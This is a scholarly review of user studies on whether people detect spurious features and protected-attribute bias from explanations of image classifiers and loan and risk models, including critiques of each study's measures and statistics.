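Nearly all of the background errors probably came from a slight change in the background across the counterfactual rows. Sixt and colleagues trained a separate network to measure each attribute and applied it to those rows. On scales from 0 to 1, limb position changed by an average of 0.66, shape by 0.62, colour by 0.44 and background by 0.045. Of the 21 people who mentioned the background change, 12 took it as evidence that the background mattered and 9 thought it too slight. In total, 13 people in the group got the background wrong.

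The size of a visible change is also a poor guide to its importance. Shape changed more than colour in these pictures, although colour had more influence on the predictions. This did not matter in the study, which asked only whether an attribute was relevant, but a reviewer deciding which bias to fix first could easily choose the wrong one. The pictures also changed limbs, colour and shape together, whereas *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends that each counterfactual ideally modify a single concept, with a varied set to cover everything the model uses.

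### Concepts that match too well

Some concept explanations show whole scenes that activate the model in a similar way, without highlighting a region that isolates the feature. The reviewer has to work out what the scenes have in common. If the model relies on the background, the same background will keep appearing.

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether people treat such repetition as a fault. Their 59 participants judged a simulated AI that classified pictures of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not. In each of 128 trials, participants first said whether the AI's decision was correct. They then saw five other images that had supposedly activated the AI in a similar way, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. For a given feature, either all five images matched the original or only two or three did.

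| Feature | Rating when all five match | Rating when they vary |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The first three features are relevant to danger, and people sensibly preferred an AI that kept track of them. The background is not relevant, so a reviewer alert to spurious features should have given lower ratings when it stayed the same. Ratings were instead slightly higher, though not significantly (p = 0.10). Forty people were indifferent to the background, 14 preferred it to match and 5 preferred it to vary. An instruction video had warned everyone that too much similarity raises doubts about whether an AI will work on other images.

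In some combinations, ratings were even higher when the fault was present. When the distance to the tracks varied, which suggests that the AI was ignoring the most important feature, people gave higher ratings if the background matched (p = 0.010). Müller and Klausing suggest that people wanted the AI to get at least something about the scene right. This finding is less certain than the general indifference, because it rests on a few modest interactions (p between 0.014 and 0.046) in an analysis that included 15 possible interactions with the background.

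Ratings of the AI's work don't directly measure whether participants noticed the repeated background. Someone could notice it, understand what it implied and still give a high score for a correct decision. Müller and Klausing think many participants answered an easier question, whether the features in the pictures were relevant to danger, and so ignored the background. Participants could also have taken the repeated background for a property of the photo collection, since all the photographs came from one railway testing facility.

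*When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) comes closer to measuring what people notice, because its 33 participants also had to name each concept in words. They could tell that something was wrong with the explanation more often than they could say what the AI had used. Some concepts were sets of five image snippets that shared only a surface detail with the original, such as red clothing. These got the lowest ratings, averaging 31.9, compared with 62.8 for snippets that matched in both action and position. Yet only 42% of the labels for them mentioned any surface detail, and others were as general as "person" or "man".

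These ratings also depended on whether participants agreed with the AI's decision. Clothing concepts, such as a red jacket, averaged between 44 and 51 when participants agreed and between 14 and 18 when they disagreed.

### Part of the object, or not?

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) asked reviewers a much narrower question. They studied the units in the second-to-last layer of a network trained on ImageNet. Each unit responds to some visual pattern, and the score for a class is a weighted sum of the units' activity. For each class, they picked the five units that contributed most to the score on average.

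For each pair of class and unit, five Mechanical Turk workers then saw a description of the class, the five images from it that most activated the unit, a heatmap for each image, and altered versions that exaggerated whatever the unit responded to. They decided whether the highlighted pattern belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, and gave a reason. The 137 workers covered 3,840 pairs and judged 468 of them (12%) to be spurious by majority vote. Labels from an earlier project brought the total to 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000, spread over 357 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

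The same unit can be valid for one class and spurious for another. For example, a unit that responds to flowers detects part of the object in images of daisies, but not in images of monarch butterflies.

The workers didn't need to suspect anything or understand the model. But their majority verdict is also the final label, so the study can't show how often they were right. For the Alpine ibex, a mountain goat, three workers said one unit focused on the mountain or background and two said it focused on the animal, so one changed vote would have reversed the result.

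Because spurious units are fairly rare, even a low error rate can make many of the flagged pairs false alarms. If each worker were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. About 44% of the pairs flagged as spurious would still be sound.

Wang and colleagues provide some reassurance by ranking images according to how strongly the flagged units respond. With $\mathcal{S}(c)$ as the set of units flagged for class $c$, and $r_i(x)$ as the activity of unit $i$ on image $x$, the ranking uses

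$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}(c)|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}},$$

where $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the unit's mean and standard deviation over the class. Otters in water come near the top and otters on land near the bottom. All 89 models they tested were less accurate on the low-ranked images overall. Many of the labels must therefore identify something that models really use, though an average over hundreds of classes can't vindicate any particular label.

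The ranking is a useful display by itself because the images at the bottom are natural counterfactuals. In a dataset of celebrity faces with a known gender bias, Wang and colleagues found units for blond and brown hair that responded to faces. The top-ranked and bottom-ranked people appeared to differ in race, a bias the researchers had not set out to find. The example is encouraging, but the reviewers were experts on spurious features.

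Researchers can now automate this judgement. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to sort concepts into relevant and irrelevant ones, and found that many decisions depended on both. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for spurious concepts by tracing the connections between concepts inside a network, without human labels, and gives freight cars and hummingbirds as examples. Both methods avoid mistakes caused by crowd workers' inattention, but someone still has to decide what counts as relevant.

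### Pictures made to please the classifier

The methods described so far start from existing images, so they can't reveal a feature that none of those images contains. *DiffExplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) generates new images instead. A text-to-image model generates an image from a prompt, the classifier scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the prompt to raise the score for the chosen class. Repeating this with new random noise produces images that the classifier confidently assigns to that class. For "dog sled", the method produced dogs, snow and trees but no sled. For "bee" it produced flowers, and for "flagpole" an American flag.

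These pictures are easy to interpret, at least when an image generator can draw the feature. A small hospital tag might be harder to draw. Pennisi and colleagues asked 100 graduate students in computer science how closely a generated picture resembled the highlighted part of a real photograph. The average rating was 3.08 out of 5, clearly higher than the 2.40 for the exaggerated images that the crowd workers had used. The study didn't test whether people notice biases, because a student could give a 5 without considering whether the classifier should use the feature.

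Pennisi and colleagues also labelled units automatically, by measuring how much of each generated picture the class object filled. Agreement with the crowd's labels was above 80% for animal classes whose units were all spurious or all non-spurious, but fell to about 50% for classes with a mixture. They blame the crowd's labels for this, because the heatmaps used for those labels often covered several attributes at once, but the disagreement alone can't show which method was wrong.

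*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), a successor from an overlapping team, adds written reports. The team trained one age classifier on faces with a gender imbalance and another on balanced data, and had a language model describe the bias in each. A hundred crowd workers rated the reports on the biased classifier at 4.20 and 4.10 out of 5, and those on the balanced one at 3.89 and 3.88. But each question stated whether the classifier had a gender bias and asked if the report identified its presence or absence. The scores therefore show that people recognise a correct description when they already know the answer. The report on the balanced classifier's older age group might mislead a reviewer without that knowledge, because it found no inherent bias but still warned about a predominance of serious faces.

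### What the reviewer must already know

None of these displays is free of assumptions about the person looking at it.

| Display | What the reviewer has to supply |
|---|---|
| Sorted grid | An idea of which attributes to compare |
| Counterfactual images | A sense of which changes are too slight to matter |
| Highlighted concepts | The attribute that the highlighted regions share |
| Matching scenes | The knowledge that a repeated detail can be a fault |
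| Units labelled by a crowd | What belongs to the object |
| Generated pictures | What the class ought to look like |

The grid did well partly because participants worked from a ready-made list of attributes. With photographs the list could be endless, and a grid of X-rays would be of little use to someone who had never considered hospital tags. Counterfactuals should suffer less without a list because they show candidate attributes, but the study did not test that. TCAV requires more from users than any display in the table because they have to supply the suspected concept, and even with a warning they only moderately preferred the sound model. A reviewer who has a readable list of concepts can then mark the bad ones, as participants do in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025).

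Crowd labelling requires the least knowledge, but asking workers whether a highlighted feature is part of the object can reveal only some biases. A worker can tell that a mountain is not part of an ibex. For the classifier that separated doctors from nurses, however, the heatmaps marked faces and hair, which are part of a doctor. Workers who answered correctly would have accepted those features, and the model's reliance on sex would have gone unreported.

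## Protected attributes and their proxies in tabular classifiers

The heatmaps for the doctor and nurse classifier marked faces and hair, and people had to infer from them that the model relied on sex. With tabular data, people don't need to make this inference if the model uses the protected attribute directly. For example, if a loan model uses a column for sex, its explanation has a bar labelled "sex". If the model uses a proxy instead, the bar has a label such as "hours worked", and nothing in the display connects it to sex.

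### A rule about working hours

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender's model refuses everyone who works part-time and approves everyone else. Among its applicants, 600 of 1,000 women and 150 of 1,000 men work part-time. The model approves 40% of the women and 85% of the men, although sex is not one of its inputs.

The explanation of each decision is simple and faithful. The model approves 62.5% of all applicants, so Shapley values that treat the features as independent give "hours worked" a score of −0.625 in every refusal and +0.375 in every approval, and give every other feature zero. To recognise the proxy, a reviewer must know that more women than men work part-time, think of that while looking at a single applicant, and guess that the difference is large. Women make up 600 of the 750 refused applicants, which is a clue, but a reviewer can't see it if the table leaves out sex.

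Some reviewers will make the connection and still not object, because part-time workers tend to earn less and a lender has good reason to consider income. But the lender could use income directly and could then approve well-paid part-timers. A reviewer looking at one bar has little reason to think of that alternative.

### Four ways to explain a risk score

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues tested how well people judge fairness when they can see the protected attribute. In 2018, they showed 160 Mechanical Turk workers predictions of whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The data came from a Florida county that used COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, but the researchers trained their own logistic regression on race, age, charge severity, prior convictions and juvenile convictions. Each participant saw one of four explanations.

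| Explanation | What the participant saw | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Plus or minus signs for the weight of each feature | The whole model |
| Demographic | For each feature category, the share of past defendants with the predicted outcome | The training data |
| Sensitivity | Changes to single features that would flip the prediction | One case |
| Case-based | The share of identical past defendants with the predicted outcome | One case |

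The study covered both bias in the model as a whole and unfairness in single decisions, where changing only the defendant's race would flip the prediction. Half of the participants judged a model trained on the raw data, and the other half judged one trained on data that the researchers had adjusted to reduce racial bias. The adjustment changed the weight for being African American from 0.177 to −0.036. Each participant rated the fairness of the predictions for six defendants on a scale from 1 to 7. For two of the six, changing only race would have flipped the raw model's prediction.

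Participants rated the raw model as less fair than the adjusted one (p = 0.03), and the race-dependent predictions as less fair than the others (p < 0.001). Explanations of single cases exposed the race-dependent predictions better than explanations of the whole model did. The difference in ratings between race-dependent and other predictions was significantly larger with the sensitivity explanation than with the influence explanation (p = 0.02), although the overall test for differences between the four styles was not significant (p = 0.07). The researchers don't report which type of explanation better exposed the model-wide bias. They suggest using explanations of the whole model to evaluate it, but in their data these explanations mainly raised fairness ratings among people who already trusted machine learning.

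Race may not fully account for the low ratings of race-dependent predictions. Race had a small weight, so it could flip only borderline predictions, and the raw model's confidence in these averaged 52%. One participant who saw the case-based explanation objected that the defendant had been compared with only 22 others, of whom little more than half reoffended. This objection to weak evidence would apply equally to a borderline prediction that did not depend on race. The doubt applies less to the sensitivity explanation because it states outright that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction.

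Even with this explicit statement, the 33.1% of participants who considered it fair to use race in predicting crime, or were neutral about it, did not rate the raw model as less fair than the adjusted one. Dodge and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity explanation lowers fairness ratings only for people who object to the use of race, but the statistical support for this is fragile. The relevant interaction was far from significant at first (p = 0.66) and became significant (p = 0.03) only after they added participants' views to the analysis and removed non-significant terms step by step. They also measured these views, which they call "prior positions", after the rating task, so the explanations could have influenced them.

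One participant called the adjusted model fair because it relied on age and prior convictions and did not discriminate by race. A reviewer might judge the use of working hours the same way, and both judgements may be wrong for the same reason. In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) describe the argument that unequal policing makes Black defendants' arrest and conviction records less reliable predictors of future offending. If so, a model that ignores race and relies on those records can overstate Black defendants' risk.

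### A bar for gender and a bar for college

Goyal and colleagues compared the two situations using a loan model that used either the applicant's gender or a proxy for it. They started with about 14,000 real loans from the lending website Prosper and assigned each borrower a gender, so that 60% of the men but only 40% of the women had repaid on time. For the proxy version, they replaced gender with the applicant's college, which was either a women's college or a mixed one. All were liberal arts colleges with similar rankings, so that reputation would not explain the model's preference. The logistic regressions trained on these data learned to favour men or, in the proxy version, applicants from mixed colleges.

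The 350 participants, recruited online, saw ten loan applications with the model's predictions. Each application listed five ordinary features, such as the loan amount and the applicant's occupation, along with either gender or college. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed. Participants predicted whether each applicant would repay on time. Afterwards, in the first mention of fairness, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the system was fair across genders.

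The model's predictions for each set of ten applicants favoured two of the five women and three of the five men. Goyal and colleagues measured the fairness of decisions by demographic parity, which they define as

$$\text{parity} = \frac{\text{share of women accepted}}{\text{share of men accepted}}.$$

The model's own parity was therefore 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. A reviewer who overturned one woman's refusal and changed nothing else would have raised parity to 1.

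When the table included gender, the bar chart lowered the average fairness rating by 0.89 points. When the table included college instead, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which was not significant. Based on the standard error, the proxy data are consistent with a drop of at most about 0.06 points, so a small sample alone doesn't explain the missing effect. The bar chart exposed gender but did practically nothing to expose the women's colleges.

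Decisions became less fair in both cases, with parity falling by 0.13 when the table included gender and by 0.10 when it included college. People who saw the bar chart accepted 13 percentage points fewer women in the gender version (about two fewer women for every three reviewers) and 7 points fewer in the college version. Their acceptance rate for men did not change significantly.

The explanation helped participants see that the model was biased against women, but it also made them more likely to go along with the model. Some of their written reasons suggest how this happened in the proxy version. Without a bar chart, participants judged a college by what they knew of it, and one had never heard of Kenyon. With the chart, some adopted the model's verdict and justified the refusal by writing that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". In the gender version, many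 participants wrote that they were trying to ignore gender. Those who mentioned it when judging a woman tended to accept her or stay neutral, but there were evidently too few of them to offset the overall tendency to follow the model.

That drift can happen without people changing their views about women. If explanations make reviewers follow a model more often, and the model refuses more women, the reviewers will refuse more women too.

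Accuracy also rose, by 4 percentage points with gender and 2 with college, but this is not much of a benefit. The researchers estimated each applicant's chance of repaying from data in which they had made women repay less often, so someone who followed the bias would tend to score higher on accuracy.

The college result depends on what participants already knew. They had to judge fairness across genders without seeing anyone's gender, and only those who recognised a women's college had any evidence of it. One participant wrote that they were fairly sure, but not certain, that Bryn Mawr was one. Most people probably know more about who works part-time, so a bar for working hours might arouse more suspicion. But a proxy made up of several weakly related columns would be harder to spot than a college. The study tested only one proxy. Every version of its model was biased, so the study can't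 show whether a "gender" bar would have alarmed people just as much in an unbiased model.

### Telling reviewers about the bias

After participants had judged ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told them all that the model was biased. In this *bias disclosure*, they explained that the acceptance rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the advantaged group, and that the model had failed this test. Some participants in the college version also received a *correlation disclosure*, a chart of how strongly each college was associated with men or women. The others learned only that models can discriminate through proxies, such as postcode for race. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

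The table gives the changes in fairness rating and parity. An asterisk marks a result that remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

| Change | Rating, gender | Parity, gender | Rating, college | Parity, college |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the explanation | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Adding the bias disclosure, no explanation | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Adding both disclosures, no explanation | – | – | −0.42* | +0.06 |
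| Adding the bias disclosure to the explanation | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| Adding both disclosures to the explanation | – | – | −0.66* | +0.16* |
| Explanation and bias disclosure, against neither | −1.01* | +0.01 | −0.27* | −0.03 |
| Explanation and both disclosures, against neither | – | – | −0.46* | +0.03 |

Without a bar chart, the bias disclosure did not significantly change reviewers' ratings or decisions in either version. Adding the correlation disclosure made reviewers rate the college model as less fair, but their decisions hardly changed. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these reviewers didn't know how the model had used the correlation, so they couldn't tell which predictions to overturn.

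In the college version, the disclosures helped when participants saw a bar chart. Those told about both the bias and the colleges accepted 10 percentage points more women, and parity rose by 0.16. Some said they changed a prediction because the model counted a women's college against the applicant. Others acknowledged the bias but still agreed with the refusal. One participant reasoned that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to". Others had forgotten which colleges were mixed.

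The bottom two rows show that people who had both an explanation and a disclosure were more aware of the bias than people who had neither, but their decisions were no fairer. The disclosures roughly offset the harm done by the bar chart. On this evidence, a lender would not get fairer decisions by adding both.

The effects of the disclosures are also less certain than the effect of the bar chart. Everyone received the bias disclosure, so no group judged a second set of applicants without it. Practice or the questionnaire after the first set, which asked about fairness across genders and which features might have caused bias, could also have changed people's decisions. When people gave lower fairness ratings, they may partly have been repeating what they had just heard.

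Another approach is to show the difference between groups instead of the feature weights. For the part-time rule, that would mean showing the 40% and 85% approval rates, so a reviewer wouldn't have to work out what "hours worked" implies. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with 48 people who made mock parole decisions. Each person decided unaided, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a display of the AI's ethnic bias. Decisions made with the display were significantly less biased by sex and ethnicity than unaided ones.

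Much of that improvement may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced. Adding the bias display improved fairness only marginally over the recommendations alone. The displayed bias was a random number unrelated to the AI's behaviour, so the study can't show whether people would use a true figure to correct a biased model.

### Two models that make the same decisions

Reviewers who judge a model by the features it uses can be wrong about its fairness even when they read the explanation correctly. *Fairness through unawareness* is the idea that a model is fair if it doesn't use the protected attribute. Critics cited in *Beyond XAI* (2023) argue that looking for bias with feature attributions takes the same approach.

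Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use a common definition by which a decision is biased if changing only the person's protected attribute would change the outcome. They prove that whenever a proxy allows the protected attribute to be inferred, there are two models that make the same decision about every real person, only one of which is biased by this definition. Suppose that all the women in a town work part-time and none of the men do. A model that refuses women and a model that refuses part-time workers would then refuse the same applicants, but only the first is biased by the definition, because changing an applicant's sex in the table has no effect on the second.

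They propose looking at whom an explanation applies to. Their explanations are minimal sets of an applicant's features that guarantee the decision, whatever the other features are. An explanation $E$ is a factor of proxy discrimination if

$$p \notin \text{vars}(E) \quad \text{and} \quad K, E \models p = v.$$

The explanation $E$ does not include the protected attribute $p$, but the known facts $K$ about real people imply that everyone who fits $E$ has the same value $v$ of $p$. In the paper's example, which uses a German credit dataset, a man called Yahya gets a good credit rating. The explanation includes his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, the purpose of his current loan (a car) and his marital status (single), but not his gender. The dataset contains no women who are both single and borrowing for a car, so the explanation can apply only to men.

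This definition catches proxies that a list of features would miss, but it is too strict to catch most real ones. In the part-time example, 80% of the refused applicants are women, but the other 20% are men, so part-time work doesn't imply that someone is a woman. The rule would pass the test despite approving women less than half as often as men. A dataset may also contain no single women only because of who was sampled, and one new applicant could change that.

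An explanation can also substitute a proxy for a protected feature. *How do I fool you?* proves that if a permitted feature is perfectly correlated with a protected one, an explanation that uses only the permitted feature can reproduce every decision of a model that uses the protected one. An explanation can therefore score highly for matching the model's outputs and still list the wrong feature.

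### When leaving out sex makes a model less fair

The opposite error is to reject a model because it uses a protected attribute. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that among applicants with identical finances 8% of women and 12% of men default. A model trained on equal numbers of men and women, without a column for sex, predicts 10% for everyone, so a lender that sets interest by predicted risk overcharges women. A model that includes sex predicts 8% and 12%, and its explanations attribute two percentage points to sex. A reviewer who checks only for protected attributes will reject this model, although it estimates women's risk correctly, and approve the one that leads to overcharging them.

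*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 personal loans from an American online lender whose model excludes race and gender. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. But loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much for their level of risk. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, so Black borrowers seem to have paid relatively little for their level of risk.

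Coots and colleagues trace these gaps partly to errors in estimating risk. The lender withheld its risk scores, so they trained a model on the same features, again without race and gender. It overestimated the risk of women and underestimated that of Black borrowers. Adding race and gender would correct both errors, but it would violate fair lending law. It also wouldn't help every disadvantaged group, because more accurate prices would be lower for women but higher for Black borrowers. The researchers had to estimate each borrower's race and gender, largely from names, which adds some uncertainty to the group figures.

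Some people think developers must remove proxies as well as the protected attribute itself, while others doubt that developers should always remove the attribute. Nyarko and colleagues point out that most of the debate about algorithms has been about whether to remove proxies too, and has taken removing the attribute for granted. In their example, tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend overestimate the risk for women if they ignore gender, so using them may keep more women in jail before trial.

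The risk that reviewers will reject a sound model just because it uses a protected attribute may be smaller than this suggests. In the study by Dodge and colleagues, the adjusted model still included race, with almost no weight, and participants rated it as fairer than the raw model. They were apparently responding to how much race counted, not just to whether it was included. Still, both models gave race a role that few people would defend, and a reviewer may find it harder to accept a large weight on race, even if it corrects an error.

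Many people's objections seem to depend on the consequences. Nyarko and colleagues surveyed members of the American public, computer scientists and lawyers about tools that assess defendants before trial. Most preferred tools that ignore race and gender. But support for using these attributes rose substantially after people read two paragraphs about how ignoring them could lead to the detention of more Black or female defendants, and the effect was similar in all three groups. Nyarko and colleagues also cite a survey of 100 crowd workers in which 21% thought it fair to use race and 26% thought it fair to use gender. When the question added that this would make predictions more accurate, these figures were 42% and 55%. These respondents were judging a policy in the abstract, but a reviewer looking at a feature explanation that includes "sex" would need the same information about consequences,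 which a list of feature weights doesn't contain.

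## How the display of feature weights changes noticing and trust

Goyal and colleagues showed feature weights only as a bar chart. The same weights can appear as a shaded table or a stack of arrows, and people may draw different conclusions from each. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman and colleagues compared six displays of one biased loan model. They ran eleven online surveys, six for the displays and five for follow-up experiments. They recruited 75 people for each survey and got usable answers from 818 in total. About three-quarters of the participants knew nothing about machine learning or were beginners, and only 22 were experts.

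The model, trained on census data, used age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. On test data it recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. After a short tutorial, participants saw seven cases, each with the model's recommendation and an explanation. Three cases were men, three were women, and the seventh was a man and a woman who matched on everything except sex. The model approved only one of that pair, so anyone who looked closely at them could see the bias without reading the weights. Every group saw some explanation, so the study can't show how many people would have suspected the model from its recommendations alone.

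### Six displays of the same model

Five software tools supplied the displays, and one of them, SHAP, supplied two. Kaufman and colleagues kept the features in the same order in every display and used the same values wherever a display showed contributions. The study therefore compares ways of presenting an explanation more than methods of calculating it. The scores are totals over the seven cases, averaged within each group.

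| Display | What it shows for one applicant | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars to the left or right for each feature, plus the probability of each outcome | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Stacked arrows that lead from a starting value to the prediction | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | The same contributions in a single red and blue bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
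| ELI5 | A table of contributions, shaded green or red | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus (CP) profiles | A small chart per feature of how the prediction would change if only that feature changed | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | An if-then rule under which the prediction stays the same, with examples | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The more bias people perceived with a display, the less they trusted the model, and this held across all six displays. Comprehension was less consistently related to trust. People understood the two SHAP displays, which contain the same numbers, about equally well, yet the force plot scored 2.4 points higher than the other on perceived bias and 6.2 points lower on trust. Better comprehension went with lower trust across the six displays, but largely because of the gap between the four that print feature weights and the two that don't, and the relationship did not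 hold among those four.

The result for CP profiles is odd, because they contain the most direct evidence of bias in the table. The chart for sex shows what the model would predict for the same applicant as a man and as a woman. Dodge and colleagues tested a similar explanation that exposed the use of race rather well, but it described the effect in words. With CP profiles, people had to find the right chart among five and compare the heights of its bars.

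### What the scores count

For each case, the comprehension questions asked whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power and which features pushed towards yes or no. The four displays with weights show the answers almost directly. With CP profiles, people had to estimate a feature's importance from how far its line or bars moved. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the inventors of these charts did not intend them to show importance. People may have scored low with CP profiles partly because the questions suited the other displays better.

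The perceived-bias score combined four yes-or-no questions. Participants gained a point for saying that the model included potentially discriminating factors, and for disagreeing that it used all the features it should, that it used no unnecessary features, and that it was fair. If each answer counted equally, the maximum over seven cases was 28, so even the force plot's average was about half of that.

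Participants could score points without identifying sex as the problem. A participant who thought a lender should check credit history would reasonably deny that the model used all the features it should, and so gain a point in every case. Seeing "sex" in the list was enough to answer yes to the question about potentially discriminating factors. The score therefore measures general suspicion, some of it well founded, rather than noticing. The researchers also repeated the questions after every case, so by the second case everyone knew that discrimination was at issue.

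Kaufman and colleagues concede that the word itself may have primed people, since gender bias in AI is a familiar topic. In a follow-up experiment with a fairer model, some participants called it discriminatory just because it included features such as sex and age. All 19 non-binary participants across the surveys judged the model they saw discriminatory, whether it was the fair or the biased one.

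The trust score is harder to interpret. For each case, participants answered five questions about how far they trusted the model to decide on a loan for them, how far they trusted it to decide for other people, whether they trusted its training data, whether they thought it was accurate, and whether computer models can be trusted with human decisions. If all five answers ran from 1 to 6, the total would lie between 35 and 210, and averages of 46 to 58 would mean that nearly everyone chose ratings close to the lowest, so the actual scoring was probably different. The averages can still rank the displays, but they don't show whether trust was high or low.

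### From comprehension to trust

Across the 438 people who saw the six displays, those who understood the model better trusted it less, with a correlation of −0.28. Kaufman and colleagues used a *mediation analysis* to find out whether perceived bias could account for this. The method splits the relationship between two variables into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that does not. It amounts to fitting two equations, where $C$ is a participant's comprehension score, $B$ perceived bias, $T$ trust, and $i_1$ and $i_2$ are constants:

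$$B = i_1 + 0.27\,C, \qquad T = i_2 + 0.05\,C - 2.35\,B.$$

Each additional point of comprehension is associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each additional point of perceived bias is associated with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Perceived bias therefore accounts for a change in trust of 0.27 × −2.35, or about −0.63, per point of comprehension. The remaining change of +0.05 is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.49). Adding the two, someone who scored ten points higher on comprehension would trust the model about 5.8 points less.

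These figures roughly match the group averages. People who saw LIME scored 17.3 points higher on comprehension than people who saw CP profiles, so the equations predict they would trust the model 10 points less, and the actual difference was 8.1 points.

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show what caused what. *Comprehension* here is each person's test score, which nobody can assign at random. People who concentrate on charts may also be more sceptical by nature, and they would score high on comprehension and perceived bias and low on trust even if none of these affected the others. Randomly assigning the displays would not fully solve this. As *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains, a mediator and the outcome can still have hidden common causes, because researchers usually randomise only the treatment. Distrust could also come first, since someone who distrusts a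 model for any reason is likely to deny that it is fair.

The scales for perceived bias and trust also overlap. Someone who thinks the model ignores important features will presumably doubt its accuracy, so the same opinion raises perceived bias and lowers trust. Some of the −2.35 must come from this overlap, but there is no way to tell how much from the study.

### Three controlled comparisons

Kaufman and colleagues ran three experiments to test for causes, changing the display or the model. In the first, they compared ordinary CP profiles with a version that showed explicit values when participants moved the mouse over a chart.

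In the second study, the researchers built a new display from the parts that had worked well, including LIME's probability bar and the bar from the force plot. One group used it to examine the biased model, and another examined a fairer one, trained to recommend loans at similar rates for men and women and for older and younger people. The fairness training lowered accuracy only from 81.4% to 79.0%.

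The third experiment used the biased model throughout. One version of the new display was more complex because it added CP profiles when participants moved the mouse over a feature. The other had its axes removed to simplify it.

The results are in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$).

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
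| Replacing the biased model with the fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using the complex display instead of the simple one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

All the effects were in the direction the researchers predicted, but most were small. If the trust scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen person who saw the fairer model would trust it more than a randomly chosen person who saw the biased one would trust theirs about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Similarly, a person who saw the version without explicit values would trust the model more than a person who saw the version with them about 57% of the time.

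The reported p-values for perceived bias and trust are all below 0.001, which is surprisingly low for groups of about 75. For two groups of $n$ people, the test statistic is roughly $d\sqrt{n/2}$. A difference of 0.20 then gives 1.22, or p = 0.22. The reported value makes sense only if the analysis counted each person's seven answers separately, as though 525 people had answered once. But a person who distrusts the model in one case will probably distrust it in the next. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, seven answers from each of $n$ people are worth

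$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{7n}{1+6\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, which is a guess, that comes to about 131 per group. The fairer model's effect on trust would survive easily (p < 0.001). The drop in trust from explicit values would be borderline (p ≈ 0.04), and the rise from the complex display would not be significant (p ≈ 0.11).

Random assignment is another weak point. The paper describes separate surveys but does not report randomly assigning participants to them. For the first experiment, the researchers reused the earlier group that had seen plain CP profiles, and people who joined at different times may have differed in other ways.

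The third experiment was meant to isolate perceived bias by changing it while leaving comprehension almost unchanged, and it came closer to this than the other two. People who could open additional charts seem to have become less suspicious of a biased model, even though the charts were accurate. However, the two versions differed in both the added charts and the missing axes, so the study can't show which difference mattered. Perceived bias and trust both changed, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other. A busier display might make a model look more thorough, which could raise trust directly and also make people more willing to call the model fair.

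In the first two experiments, trust changed slightly more than perceived bias did. If displaying feature weights affected trust only by changing perceived bias, trust would normally change less, because the two scores are not perfectly correlated. The differences are small enough to be chance or measurement error, but the display may also have affected trust in other ways.

### Expecting a loan, and expecting a fair refusal

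One such route is personal benefit. Participants also said whether the model would probably give them a loan, and whether it would probably refuse them correctly. They expected a loan in 52% of cases and a correct refusal in another 34%. Kaufman and colleagues call either belief *behavioural alignment*. When participants held either belief, trust was much higher ($d$ = 1.26) and perceived bias much lower ($d$ = −0.98), effects several times larger than those of any display.

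The figure of 1.26 covers both expecting a loan and accepting a refusal, so it isn't the effect of expecting a loan alone. Because these two beliefs account for about 86% of cases, the figure mostly compares people who held one of them with people who expected the model to refuse them wrongly, and who could hardly be expected to trust it. Expecting a loan by itself raised the trust score by 3.72 points per case, compared with 1.54 for accepting a refusal.

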